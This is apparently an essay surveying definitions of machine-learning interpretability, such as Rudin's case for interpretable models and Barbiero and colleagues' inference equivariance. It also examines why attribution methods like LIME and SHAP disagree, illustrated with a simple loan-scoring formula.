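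Räz calls this variety benign and compares it to mathematical proof. Different theorems need different methods, but mathematicians can check whether a given proof works. Similarly, he argues, it is clear what a person understands about a GAM or a tree, even though they understand each by different means. The comparison may support more unity than Räz wants. Proofs by different methods all meet the same standard, that each step follows from earlier ones. If interpretability is like proof, there should be a common standard for whether someone has grasped a function. Successful prediction is one candidate, and the definition known as inference equivariance builds on it.

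### Whether the concept is needed

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, doubts that interpretability is a clear or important concept. The word has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a technical property, such as having few inputs, captures it. People also usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justified decisions or the absence of discrimination. Treating a lack of interpretability as the problem means "characterizing one possible solution as the problem itself" and overlooking other solutions. For example, a regulator could look for discrimination without seeing the model, by comparing refusal rates among equally reliable borrowers from different groups.

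Like Beisbart and Räz, Krishnan separates explaining an output from justifying it. A summary by Pedeferri (2021), also titled *Against Interpretability*, compares a causal account of a neural network to an account of a person's firing neurons, which would not justify that person's answer. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

Räz replies that variety doesn't make interpretability ill-defined and is no reason to stop pursuing it as a goal in itself. His four cases answer Krishnan's first complaint fairly well, at least for simple models, because he can state what a person grasps in each. They answer the second less well. Räz says that decision subjects must know what a model predicts about them before they can challenge it, but the applicant can know that prediction without grasping the whole function. However, comparing refusal rates can reveal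 a disparity without showing which input produces it, and a bank that wants to correct the model needs to know which input that is. Krishnan's advice to start from the aim therefore seems right, but some aims require understanding the model.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should use interpretable models for decisions such as bail and parole instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. One reason is that a post-hoc explanation can't match a black box perfectly, because an explanation that did could replace the model. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a person affected by a decision can't tell whether their case is among the 10% it gets wrong. This argument applies to simpler models that stand in for the original, but not to every explanation.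 For example, the statement that an applicant would have received the loan without the missed payment can be completely true and still be much shorter than the model.

Rudin also denies that interpretable models must be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful entries, such as age or debt, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results helped the team correct the data and improve the predictions.

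Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending that requires more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the questionnaires will contain an error. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules had similar error rates. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. An algorithm called CORELS found the list by minimising

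share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, a further rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place.

Rudin proposes a mandate that would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require companies to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Rudin says there can never be a single definition of interpretability, because what counts varies by field. The mandate is consistent with this because it needs only a workable standard for each field, and Räz likewise considers the variety harmless. But regulators would have to write those standards, which could be hard. For example, Rudin recommends models with few terms because people can handle only about seven items at once, yet also says that COMPAS, with its 130 factors, would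 apparently be interpretable if its owner published it.

### How well people use simple models

Neither Räz's analysis nor Rudin's proposal shows that people can use these models. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out the outputs of a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, using artificial data with two to five inputs. For the last two, participants filled in a worksheet of multiplications and sums. They then had to say what the model would output after a small change to one input. Guessing would have been right half the time. Among the 930 participants who passed an attention check and said they had tried, the shares of correct answers were:

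| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Accuracy on the trees fell as the number of steps grew, consistent with Räz's point about size. On the original input, the difference between logistic regression and the neural network was not statistically significant. Dervovic and colleagues also found that 36 skilled participants could not reliably reproduce small logistic regressions from their weights. Participants did much better with a version that replaced the probability curve with straight lines, so that a change in an input had the same effect on most people's risk.

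Being able to predict a model's outputs doesn't guarantee noticing its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used two or eight inputs, and participants either saw its weights or did not. Those who saw the weights of the two-input model predicted its outputs best. But they followed its advice no more closely than people who used the eight-input model without seeing its weights, although following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

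The last test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overpriced it because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who did not. The result held in a second experiment with lower prices. In the fourth experiment, the difference nearly disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual apartments, which suggests that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself.

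Newer evidence supports Räz's two paradigms. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) trained small neural networks to classify wines and mushrooms from six inputs, then approximated the networks with trees or linear weights. They showed 340 people a tree, a set of weights or a mixture of the two. Participants predicted the network's output in 40 cases, sometimes with the explanation hidden. In another 40, they tried to change the output by altering one input.

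Trees worked better in some cases and weights in others. On the mushroom data, where the relationships were less linear, people looking at a tree predicted 78.7% of outputs correctly, against 65.6% for people looking at weights. On the wine data, people with weights succeeded in changing the output 43.6% of the time, against 26.8% for people with trees. Hiding the tree reduced accuracy on the mushroom data to 63.9%, while hiding the weights made no significant difference. Interviews in an earlier study with 24 students suggest why. Some students remembered only which inputs had weights that raised or lowered the output, which was enough for a rough guess, whereas a tree required them to recall exact thresholds in the right order.

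These figures probably make both forms look better than they are, because Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people who failed questions about how to read the screen and the explanations. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) tested four short forms of loan and fraud models and got better results with an easier task. Between 92% and 100% of responses correctly identified how a stated condition affected the prediction. Preferences differed by profession. Finance and risk staff chose a "directional" rule in 57% of assessments and point-based rules in 29%, while AI researchers chose the directional rule in 18% and point-based rules in 72%.

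## A proposed single definition based on predicting the model

Kim and colleagues called a method interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this idea as inference equivariance. The definition compares two ways of getting from a model's input to an answer in the user's own terms. In the first, the model computes an output, which is then translated into the user's terms. In the second, the input is translated first, and the user works out the answer without the model. The model is interpretable to that user if both ways always give the same answer.

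### Two routes to one answer

Write m for the model, τ for the translation and h for the user's mental model, meaning the user's own way of working out the answer. The definition requires that, for every input x,

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

The example in the paper uses images of the digits zero and one, some of them red. The model receives two numbers for each image and returns a third:

| Image | X₁ | X₂ | Output |
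|---|---|---|---|
| A red zero | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A zero that isn't red | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A one that isn't red | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The columns mean nothing to the user without a translation, which turns X₁ = 1 into "it is a one", X₂ = 1 into "it is red" and an output of 1 into "it is even". For the zero that isn't red, the model turns (0, 0) into 1, which translates as "even". The other route translates the input first, giving "not a one and not red". A user who knows that all the images show zeros or ones concludes that this is a zero and also answers "even". Mathematicians draw the two routes as the sides of a square and say that the diagram commutes if both routes always give the same answer.

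The table leaves out one possible input, the red one. Two models could agree on all three rows, yet one could return 0 for red and the other 1. The user would expect "odd", so the diagram commutes only for the model that returns 0. The definition requires the routes to agree on every possible input, including untested ones. If they agree on only some inputs, Barbiero and colleagues call the model partially interpretable, so interpretability comes in degrees.

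Nobody can check every input to a model of realistic size. Even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years.

### Three further symmetries

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, keep inference equivariance but conclude that predicting a model's output is "essential (but not enough)". They add three conditions and hypothesise that the four together are sufficient. They describe all four as symmetries. A symmetry is a change that leaves some structure intact, as rotating a circle leaves its shape unchanged.

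Information invariance is meant to make the check feasible by requiring the model to compress its input into a much smaller set of quantities that keep everything relevant to the output. If a model reduces the 100 pixels to two yes-or-no features, "one" and "red", the user has four combinations to check instead of 2¹⁰⁰. But this check covers only the step from features to output. Someone still has to establish that the model finds a one in the pixels whenever a person would, which is again a question about 2¹⁰⁰ possible images.

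Concept-closure invariance rules out bad translations. If both X₁ = 0 and X₁ = 1 were translated as "it is a one", the diagram would not commute. A sound translation keeps each term attached to the same objects, so "black" can become the French "noir" but not "un". The loan formula could fail this condition, despite its simple arithmetic, if the bank counted an unused credit limit as debt and the applicant did not, because they would mean different things by "debt". The condition also explains why a small decision tree can be uninterpretable when its inputs are single pixels, for which people have no concepts.

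A sound translation can still mislead. In 2025, Barbiero and colleagues described a model with Latin labels that uses "unum" (one) for zeros and "nulla" (none) for ones. If the translation turns "unum" into "zero" and "nulla" into "one", the diagram commutes, although each label means the opposite of what a Latin speaker would expect. They conclude that developers also need to match the model's labels to human ones.

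Structural invariance requires the model to have a form that the user can reason with. Suppose a bank flags an application when exactly one of two sources, the applicant's form and the credit register, lists a debt. A student who can only add up weights cannot reproduce this rule, because each listing has to raise the score, so two listings would raise it further when they should not trigger a flag. A researcher who can also use a term that applies only when both sources list a debt can subtract the excess. Barbiero and colleagues use this kind of function, called exclusive or, to show that the same model can be interpretable to a researcher but not to a student.

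They exclude attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP because these violate information invariance. Attribution works on the original inputs, such as pixels, and doesn't guarantee that any smaller set of quantities contains everything relevant. Someone who wants to verify that they can predict the model must therefore still consider every possible image. This argument depends on the number of inputs, so it has little force for a model with only three, like the loan formula. Barbiero and colleagues raised an objection in 2025 that applies to small models too. A post-hoc explanation requires two diagrams to commute, meaning that the explanation must match the model and the user must match the explanation. If each match held for 90% of applicants, the user and the model might agree on only 80%.

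### The Standard Interpretable Model

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, June 2026), written with several of the same co-authors, removes prediction from the list of symmetries. It starts from premises about what a particular user needs, then turns them into symmetries and finally into mathematical constraints. A developer can then discourage violations by penalising them during training, or rule them out for every input by building the constraints into the model's architecture.

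They work this out for a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, and arrive at three symmetries:

- The model's score for a concept must rise whenever the user would say that the concept applies more strongly.
- The output must stay the same unless one of the shared concepts changes.
- The output must depend on the concepts in a way that the user can handle, for example linearly.

Predicting the output is now one of several things a user might want to do with an interpretable model, along with debugging it and verifying its decisions.

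An experiment with three models that process both images and text shows why the first symmetry can't be assumed. The researchers made copies of a handwritten digit in increasingly strong red and asked each model which of two copies was redder. The models disagreed with one another in most cases and often got the order wrong. For two of them, the answer could depend on which image came first. The researchers then corrected the worst model without retraining it, by matching each image to the nearest of a series of reference images sorted by redness.

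The paper rates linear models, decision trees, LIME and SHAP as failing all three symmetries because they assume that their inputs are already concepts the user shares. That assumption is false for pixels but reasonable for income, debt and missed payments. The ratings therefore describe what a type of method guarantees for any data and don't show that the loan formula is uninterpretable.

Barbiero and colleagues also call the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "an artefact of model design". They trained small language models on simple stories, using 623 concepts. A model that predicted the next word from the concepts alone had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model, meaning it predicted the text much worse. Adding a second component that could use any information in the text closed most of the gap. In their own design, the second component cannot influence how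 the concept-based one learns, so a developer can switch it off and keep the interpretable part intact.

But while the second component is on, the output depends on more than the shared concepts, which violates the second symmetry. Switching the component off satisfies the symmetry but brings back most of the loss in accuracy. The experiment shows that an accurate model can contain an interpretable one, but it doesn't show that the trade-off has disappeared.

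### Objections to the definition

Under inference equivariance, every function is interpretable to some possible user. If the user's mental model is the model itself, and the input and output are left untranslated, the two routes are identical. Even a network with a million random weights is therefore interpretable to anyone who could do the arithmetic. Causal abstraction, a related definition, becomes similarly trivial if the mapping it uses is unrestricted.

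Barbiero and colleagues accept this consequence. They answer that interpretability is relative to a user, and that an interpretable function may still be too hard for most people. This reply is fair, because calling a model interpretable to a particular applicant is far more informative than calling it interpretable to someone or other. Structural invariance makes this dependence on the user part of the theory by allowing only mental models of a kind that the user can have.

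Whether a model counts as interpretable then depends on which mental models those are, and Barbiero and colleagues assume that this is already known. It is hard to find out, since many people in the experiment by Slack and colleagues got a small logistic regression wrong even with a worksheet. The Standard Interpretable Model relies on user studies to establish which premises suit a given group of people, and on mathematics to establish whether a model satisfies them. This division is sensible, but it makes a mathematical proof of interpretability only as reliable as the psychological evidence for its premises.

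The 2026 version of inference equivariance requires only that the user could have a suitable mental model, not that the user does have one. An applicant who can multiply and subtract could have the loan formula in mind, so the formula meets this requirement even if the bank keeps it secret. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that a user whose mental models are compatible with the model can predict its results, but this follows only if the user also finds out which of the compatible models the bank is using.

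Finally, a correct prediction need not explain anything. The length of a flagpole's shadow lets us deduce the pole's height without explaining it, and the clerk who goes by past refusals can predict new ones without knowing the weights. Barbiero and colleagues reply that the concepts and parameters used in the calculation are the direct causes of a model's output, so a user who matches the model on all of them has grasped the causes. They add that full interpretability requires the user to keep matching the model when someone changes the parameters.

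This test does distinguish the clerk from someone who knows the formula. Suppose the bank reduces the penalty for a missed payment from 1 to 0.5. An applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 5 and one missed payment now scores 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 and gets the loan. Someone who knows the formula and hears of the change will predict the approval, but the clerk has only seen the bank refuse such applicants and will still predict a refusal. However, the test requires more than the original definition, which compared only inputs and outputs.

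### Unifying and stipulating

A definition unifies if it shows that people who seemed to mean different things by a word were describing special cases of one thing. A definition that only sets how the word will be used from now on is a stipulation, which can be useful but can't show that the earlier disagreement was only apparent. We can tell the two apart by checking whether the new definition agrees with earlier ones about the cases they were made for.

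Inference equivariance unifies Kim and colleagues' definition with an older one from logic. Alfred Tarski and his co-authors called one theory interpretable in another if a translation turns every theorem of the first into a theorem of the second. Barbiero and colleagues describe their definition as a special case of Tarski's.

The 2026 paper also claims to cover Murdoch and colleagues' definitions, but this is wrong for their main one, which concerns relationships in the data. Inference equivariance does not involve comparing the model with the world, so a loan formula that predicts repayment badly can satisfy it perfectly.

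Räz's two paradigms fit the symmetries better. A linear model suits users who reason by adding up effects, and a tree suits users who reason by dividing up cases. Both kinds of user can predict the output, so prediction supplies the common standard that Räz did not find in the mathematics of the models. But the two forms of reasoning remain just as different, and the theory takes them as inputs.

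The Standard Interpretable Model makes this explicit. Barbiero and colleagues call it a template for theories of interpretability, and compare changing its premises to changing Euclid's postulates, which produces a different geometry. It offers one method for writing definitions, but people who put different premises into it can still disagree about whether a model is interpretable. This limits their answer to the textbook author Kevin Murphy, who wrote that there would never be a universal mathematical definition, because even if the form of their definition is universal, its content varies with the user.

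### Three rival proposals

Physicists have proposed a definition that depends less on the user. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines interpretability as the ability to understand or approximate a model's inner workings, and calls it "primarily a feature of the *form*" of the model. Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whatever the value of the gravitational constant. By the same reasoning, the loan formula would be just as interpretable if a missed payment subtracted three points.

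They define explainability as the ability to connect an interpreted model to existing scientific knowledge. For example, astronomers use simple formulas for the density of dark matter around galaxies. Astronomers know how each parameter affects the curve but not why the curve has that shape, so the formulas are interpretable without being fully explainable. The loan formula would become explainable if research on borrowers showed why missed payments predict default.

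The distinction is helpful, but Gambhir and colleagues don't apply it consistently. They also call interpretability subjective, because the designer or user decides what they can interpret, and they class proprietary models as uninterpretable even when their form is simple. They say their definitions follow common usage in AI, but the interviews by Dhaini and colleagues showed that there is no single common usage, so the definitions are stipulations.

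Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that explainable AI is "causality in disguise" and that researchers disagree about explanations because they have neglected the standard for a correct one, the true causal model of the system. Karimi sorts existing methods by six questions. Two are about the data (how it is distributed and what factors produce it), two are about the model (how it turns inputs into outputs and how its internal mechanisms work), and two are about a decision (why the model made it and why a different input would have changed it). Karimi defines an answer as accurate and complete if it matches what the true causal model implies, and proves that the true causal model is enough to answer all six questions and that any other causal model gets at least one of them wrong.

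The first result follows almost immediately from the definition of a correct answer. The second assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions, which is nearly the same as the conclusion. Karimi denies that this is a tautology and says that the theorems describe an ideal, like the best possible classifier in statistics, which researchers approximate but rarely have. That is a good reason to state the ideal, but the theorems can't also be evidence that explanation is causal, because Karimi unifies the questions through a definition of a correct answer that already assumes it.

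The theorems also refer only to the causal model that generated the data, which Karimi distinguishes from the predictive model. A complete account of why people repay their loans would not contain the weights in the bank's formula. Answering the questions about the model would also require a causal account of the bank's software.

Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, distinguishes interpreting, which is making sense of something, from explaining, which is giving an account meant to help someone else make sense of it. An analyst at the bank interprets the formula and the applicant's file, then explains the refusal in a letter. The applicant interprets the letter, perhaps not as the analyst intended.

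The General Framework for Generating Explanations (GFGE) divides the work into five roles. Three gather information from the data, the model and the output. The fourth covers any further post-hoc analysis, and the fifth selects what to tell the recipient. In LIME, the fourth role varies the inputs and fits a simple model to the results, and the fifth turns that model's weights into a list of important inputs. A record lists the source, assumptions and limitations of each claim. It might show, for example, that a letter recommends a change without evidence that the applicant can make it.

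Zhong's scheme unifies descriptions of how people produce explanations. Zhong stipulates its definitions of interpreting and explaining as working definitions, and acknowledges that a method can fit the scheme and still produce false or useless explanations.

### Where the proposals conflict

Some of the conflicts are about where to draw the line between interpretability and explainability. If the inputs to the loan formula are renamed x, y and z, Gambhir and colleagues would still call the formula interpretable, because its form hasn't changed, but no longer explainable. Barbiero and colleagues would call it no longer interpretable, because the user and the model don't share concepts. Both groups could still agree on every fact about the formula and what the user knows.

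Other conflicts would remain even if everyone used the words in the same way. Gambhir and colleagues hold that interpretable models are fundamentally limited in the range of patterns they can fit, whereas Barbiero and colleagues blame that limit on poor design. Experiments can help test these views. Results so far from language models trained on stories support the first view at least as well as the second, since the part restricted to concepts was much less accurate.

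Karimi and Zhong disagree about what an explanation has to achieve. Under Zhong's scheme, a bank could send the applicant an account based on correlations, as long as it recorded the limitations and didn't present the correlations as causes. Karimi accepts such accounts for spotting patterns or biases, but not as complete answers to an applicant who asks how the decision could have been different.

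## Attribution methods that give different reasons for the same decision

A bank that uses the loan formula can read its reasons off the weights. If it uses a large neural network instead, it needs another way to identify what counted against an applicant. Attribution methods, which score each input's contribution to an output, are a common choice. The two best known, LIME and SHAP, often give different reasons for the same decision. They can disagree even about the loan formula, without anyone having made a mistake.

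### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which treats the model as a black box. It creates many variations of the input, for instance by deleting words from a text, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the results, and gives variations that resemble the original more influence. Formally, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

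Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, z is a variation of the input, and z′ is a simplified description of z, such as which words are present. Ω(g) penalizes the complexity of g. The closeness weight is π(z) = exp(−D(z)²/σ²), where D(z) is the distance from the original input and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance.

In one test, a classifier sorted messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with either subject. Ribeiro and colleagues claim only that LIME is faithful near the case being explained. If the model curves sharply even there, no weighted sum will fit it well, so they suggest measuring the fit and reporting it to the user.

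For the loan model, we could vary the three inputs slightly and fit a weighted sum without a complexity penalty. Because the formula is a weighted sum, the fit would return the formula's weights of 0.05, −0.1 and −1. From these weights, the applicant can learn how the score responds to a change in each input, but not how much each input contributed to the score of 0.

### How Shapley values divide a score

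In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treats a model's inputs as the participants. The simplest version starts from a reference applicant, replaces the reference values with the real applicant's values one at a time, and records how the score changes. The change can depend on the order, so the Shapley value of input i is the average over all orders:

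φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not include i. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Order matters only if inputs interact, as they do in the MARS model:

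score = 0.01 × (income − 30)₊ × (20 − debt)₊ − missed payments

A reference applicant has an income of 50, a debt of 5 and no missed payments. Replacing the income with 40 lowers the score by 1.5 if the debt is still 5, but by only 1 if the debt is already 10. The Shapley value of income is the average of these two changes, −1.25.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive attribution, the Shapley values, meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the output, and an absent input must get zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution must not fall. They also showed that LIME's fitting procedure returns Shapley values with the right closeness weights and no complexity penalty.

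### One applicant, two reference applicants

For a linear model, each Shapley value is the input's weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the reference value. Here are the results for the refused applicant against two others who would both get the loan:

| | Reference with income 50, debt 5, no missed payments | Reference with income 30, debt 5, no missed payments |
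|---|---|---|
| Reference's score | 2 | 1 |
| Income | 0.05 × (40 − 50) = −0.5 | 0.05 × (40 − 30) = +0.5 |
| Debt | −0.1 × (10 − 5) = −0.5 | −0.1 × (10 − 5) = −0.5 |
| Missed payments | −1 × (1 − 0) = −1 | −1 × (1 − 0) = −1 |
| Total difference | −2 | −1 |

Income counts against the applicant in one column and in the applicant's favour in the other. Both calculations are correct and use the same model, applicant and method, but they give contrastive explanations based on different comparisons. One explains why the applicant scored 2 points less than the first person, and the other explains why the applicant scored 1 point less than the second.

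Lundberg and Lee's proof doesn't determine which column to use, because the solution is unique only after someone has chosen how to fill in the absent inputs. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) found that several methods with the same mathematical guarantee gave different attributions because they used different reference cases. In one example, a model trained on data from the lender Lending Club would have rejected a high-income borrower. With all applications as the reference cases, the borrower's income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio each received an attribution of 0.00. With only accepted applications, income and credit score each received 0.02, and the debt-to-income ratio received 0.03.

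Averaging over references can also hide a reason. Income's values in the two columns above average to 0, as if it had played no part. Merrick and Taly found that in a model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had a tiny average attribution, although it had the largest in more than 60% of individual comparisons.

When inputs are correlated, attributions also depend on how a method fills in unknown inputs. Merrick and Taly imagine a moving company whose model recommends every man and no woman. In the company's data, 90% of applicants are men, and all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.9, so the method must divide the difference of 0.1 between lifting and sex. SHAP's original definition fills in unknown inputs from applicants who share the known ones. Knowing that someone lifts well then implies that he is a man, so lifting and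 sex get 0.05 each, even though the model ignores lifting. A version that fills in unknown inputs independently of the known ones gives the whole 0.1 to sex.

The equal split is a reasonable measure of how much each fact would help someone guess the output, but it could mislead an auditor looking for discrimination because it misrepresents what the model uses.

### How often methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw numbers were not comparable across methods. They cared about whether the methods picked the same top inputs, ranked them in the same order and agreed on whether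 each input counted for or against the decision. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Four compare two methods' lists of top inputs. The first is the share of inputs that appear on both lists, and the other three count only those that also have the same rank, the same sign, or the same rank and sign. The last two measures compare how the methods order a chosen set of inputs. One is a rank correlation, and the other is the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order.

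They applied these measures to six methods and to models trained on tables, news texts and images. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about defendants, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations in several cases, meaning they tended to rank features in opposite orders. On the news texts, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. But LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that uses a fitting method like LIME's, agreed closely on images, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

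In a second study, 25 people, 12 of whom had also been interviewed, chose between conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The most common reasons for their choices were a method's theory or publication date (33%) and a match with their own intuition (32%). Intuition is a poor guide here, because one purpose of an explanation is to reveal when a model works in ways nobody expected.

Fourteen participants said they encountered disagreement between explanations in their daily work. Seven resolved it by personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to resolve it, and two used other measures, such as fidelity to the model. The paper reports that 86% used rules of thumb or were unsure, but that is 12 of only 14 people.

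*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection in satellite radar images, shows that attributions also change with the settings of a single method. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction, using 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, the models differed on at least one of their top three inputs. On census data, an audit might find sex among the top three for a logistic regression but not for a tree-based model that gave the same answer. Both attributions could be right, because two models can reach the same answer in different ways.

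### Eight methods of one kind

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, proved that eight common methods, LIME and KernelSHAP among them, are local approximations of the same kind. Each looks for the linear model g that differs least from the original model f, on average, over a neighbourhood of the input:

minimise the average of ℓ(f, g) over variations drawn from the neighbourhood

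The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and in ℓ, the measure of error. Five of the eight are:

| Method | Neighbourhood | What the linear model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Vanishingly small changes to the inputs | The model's slope |
| SmoothGrad | Small random changes to the inputs | The model's slope |
| Integrated Gradients | The straight line from zero to the input | The model's slope |
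| LIME | Versions with some inputs removed, weighted by closeness | The model's output |
| KernelSHAP | Versions with some inputs removed, weighted by Shapley's rule | The model's output |

This explains a pattern in the earlier study. The gradient and SmoothGrad use similar neighbourhoods and agreed strongly, while both disagreed with Integrated Gradients.

Han and colleagues also proved that no explanation can be accurate in every neighbourhood unless the model is as simple as the explanation. With the small decision tree, for example, a method that uses only incomes from 35 to 45 gives income no weight, but one whose range extends to 60 gives income a positive weight because it includes the jump at 50. A request for the best explanation therefore needs to specify a neighbourhood.

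They recommend a method only if it can recover the original model whenever that model is linear. This is a sensible minimum, but it can't settle the loan example, because both columns of Shapley values follow from a perfectly recovered formula and differ only in the reference applicant. The common form unifies how the methods approximate a model, but it leaves open which comparison the applicant should get, and whether the applicant wants a comparison at all or the effect of a change. It also doesn't cover some well-known methods, such as DeepLIFT and the image method Grad-CAM.

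### What an attribution can't reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that a positive attribution from a complete and linear method, such as SHAP or Integrated Gradients, can be a very unreliable sign that increasing the input would raise the output, though people often read it that way. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the reference cases. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions that each take one input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

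The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around the case in question, and some reference cases lie outside the range of interest.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to include functions that combine any local behaviour of interest with straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Suppose someone wants to tell two local behaviours apart, such as a score that rises with income and one that falls. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that any test based only on the attribution satisfies

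specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the worst-case chance of reporting a fall when the score falls, and specificity is the worst-case chance of not reporting a fall when the score rises. A coin toss achieves 0.5 for each, and no such test can guarantee a better combination.

A variant of the loan model shows why. In the original formula, income contributes 1.5 points at an income of 30 and 2 points at 40. In the variant, the contribution rises from 1.5 at 30 to 2.1 at 38, then falls to 1.9 at 42, passing through 2 at 40. Against a reference income of 30, both models give an income of 40 an attribution of +0.5. Completeness fixes the difference in score between those two incomes, but not the slope at either. A small pay rise from 40 would therefore raise the applicant's score under the first model and lower it under the second.

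The theorem concerns the worst case, so real models might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten neural networks for each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They checked whether an input's attribution showed if the output was sensitive to that input, and which direction of change in the input would raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and gradients did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did well on the image datasets.

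The theorem does not apply to linear models. An applicant who knows that the bank's formula is linear and that the reference income was 50 can divide the attribution of −0.5 by −10, the difference between their income and the reference, to recover the weight of 0.05. Without those facts, the applicant might take −0.5 to mean that a higher income lowers the score.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that anyone with a specific question about a model should answer it by running the model on changed inputs. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs detect sensitivity to any of ten inputs more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided that the output can't change too abruptly. A bank can do this because it has its own model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) extends the warning to gradients and counterfactual explanations, which also reveal little about a model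 if it is assumed only to be smooth. They become informative if the model can be assumed to be simple or robust.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, on ranking correlated inputs. Suppose a bank's data contain both total debt and monthly repayments. One model might rely mainly on debt, and another, equally accurate, mainly on repayments. A ranking that stays the same for both models must be wrong about one of them or leave the two inputs unranked, so no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof takes four lines, and a computer has checked it in the proof language Lean. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) suggests giving correlated inputs one attribution as a group, which would avoid ranking debt against repayments.

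### Attempts to make methods agree

When attribution methods disagree, one response is to combine them. Banegas-Luna, Pérez-Sánchez and Martínez-Cortés (2025) tested this in *WISCA* on six artificial datasets, which they created from known formulas so that they knew which inputs mattered. They rescaled each method's attributions to between 0 and 1, gave more weight to confident or accurate predictions, and pooled the results. The combination consistently matched the most reliable single method.

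That is useful for finding which inputs a model relies on overall, but it doesn't suit a refusal letter. The published rescaling subtracts the smallest attribution from each one and divides the result by the range. It turns the first column of the loan example, −0.5, −0.5 and −1, into 1, 1 and 0, so the strongest reason for the refusal gets the lowest value. Pooling over many cases also removes what was particular to this applicant.

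*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) automatically searches for ways to split cases into groups within which attribution methods agree. It traces disagreement to how methods treat interactions and correlated inputs. In the paper's example, an output contains the term 3X₁X₂, where X₂ is equally often 1 and −1. A method that considers X₁ alone averages over X₂ and attributes 0 to X₁, while a method that includes the whole interaction attributes 3x₁x₂. Among cases with X₂ = 1, both give 3x₁.

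The method produces agreement by narrowing the question to how a case compares with others in its group. A refused applicant who missed payments might then learn how they compare with others who missed payments, when they wanted to know why people who hadn't missed payments got the loan.

### Errors and different questions

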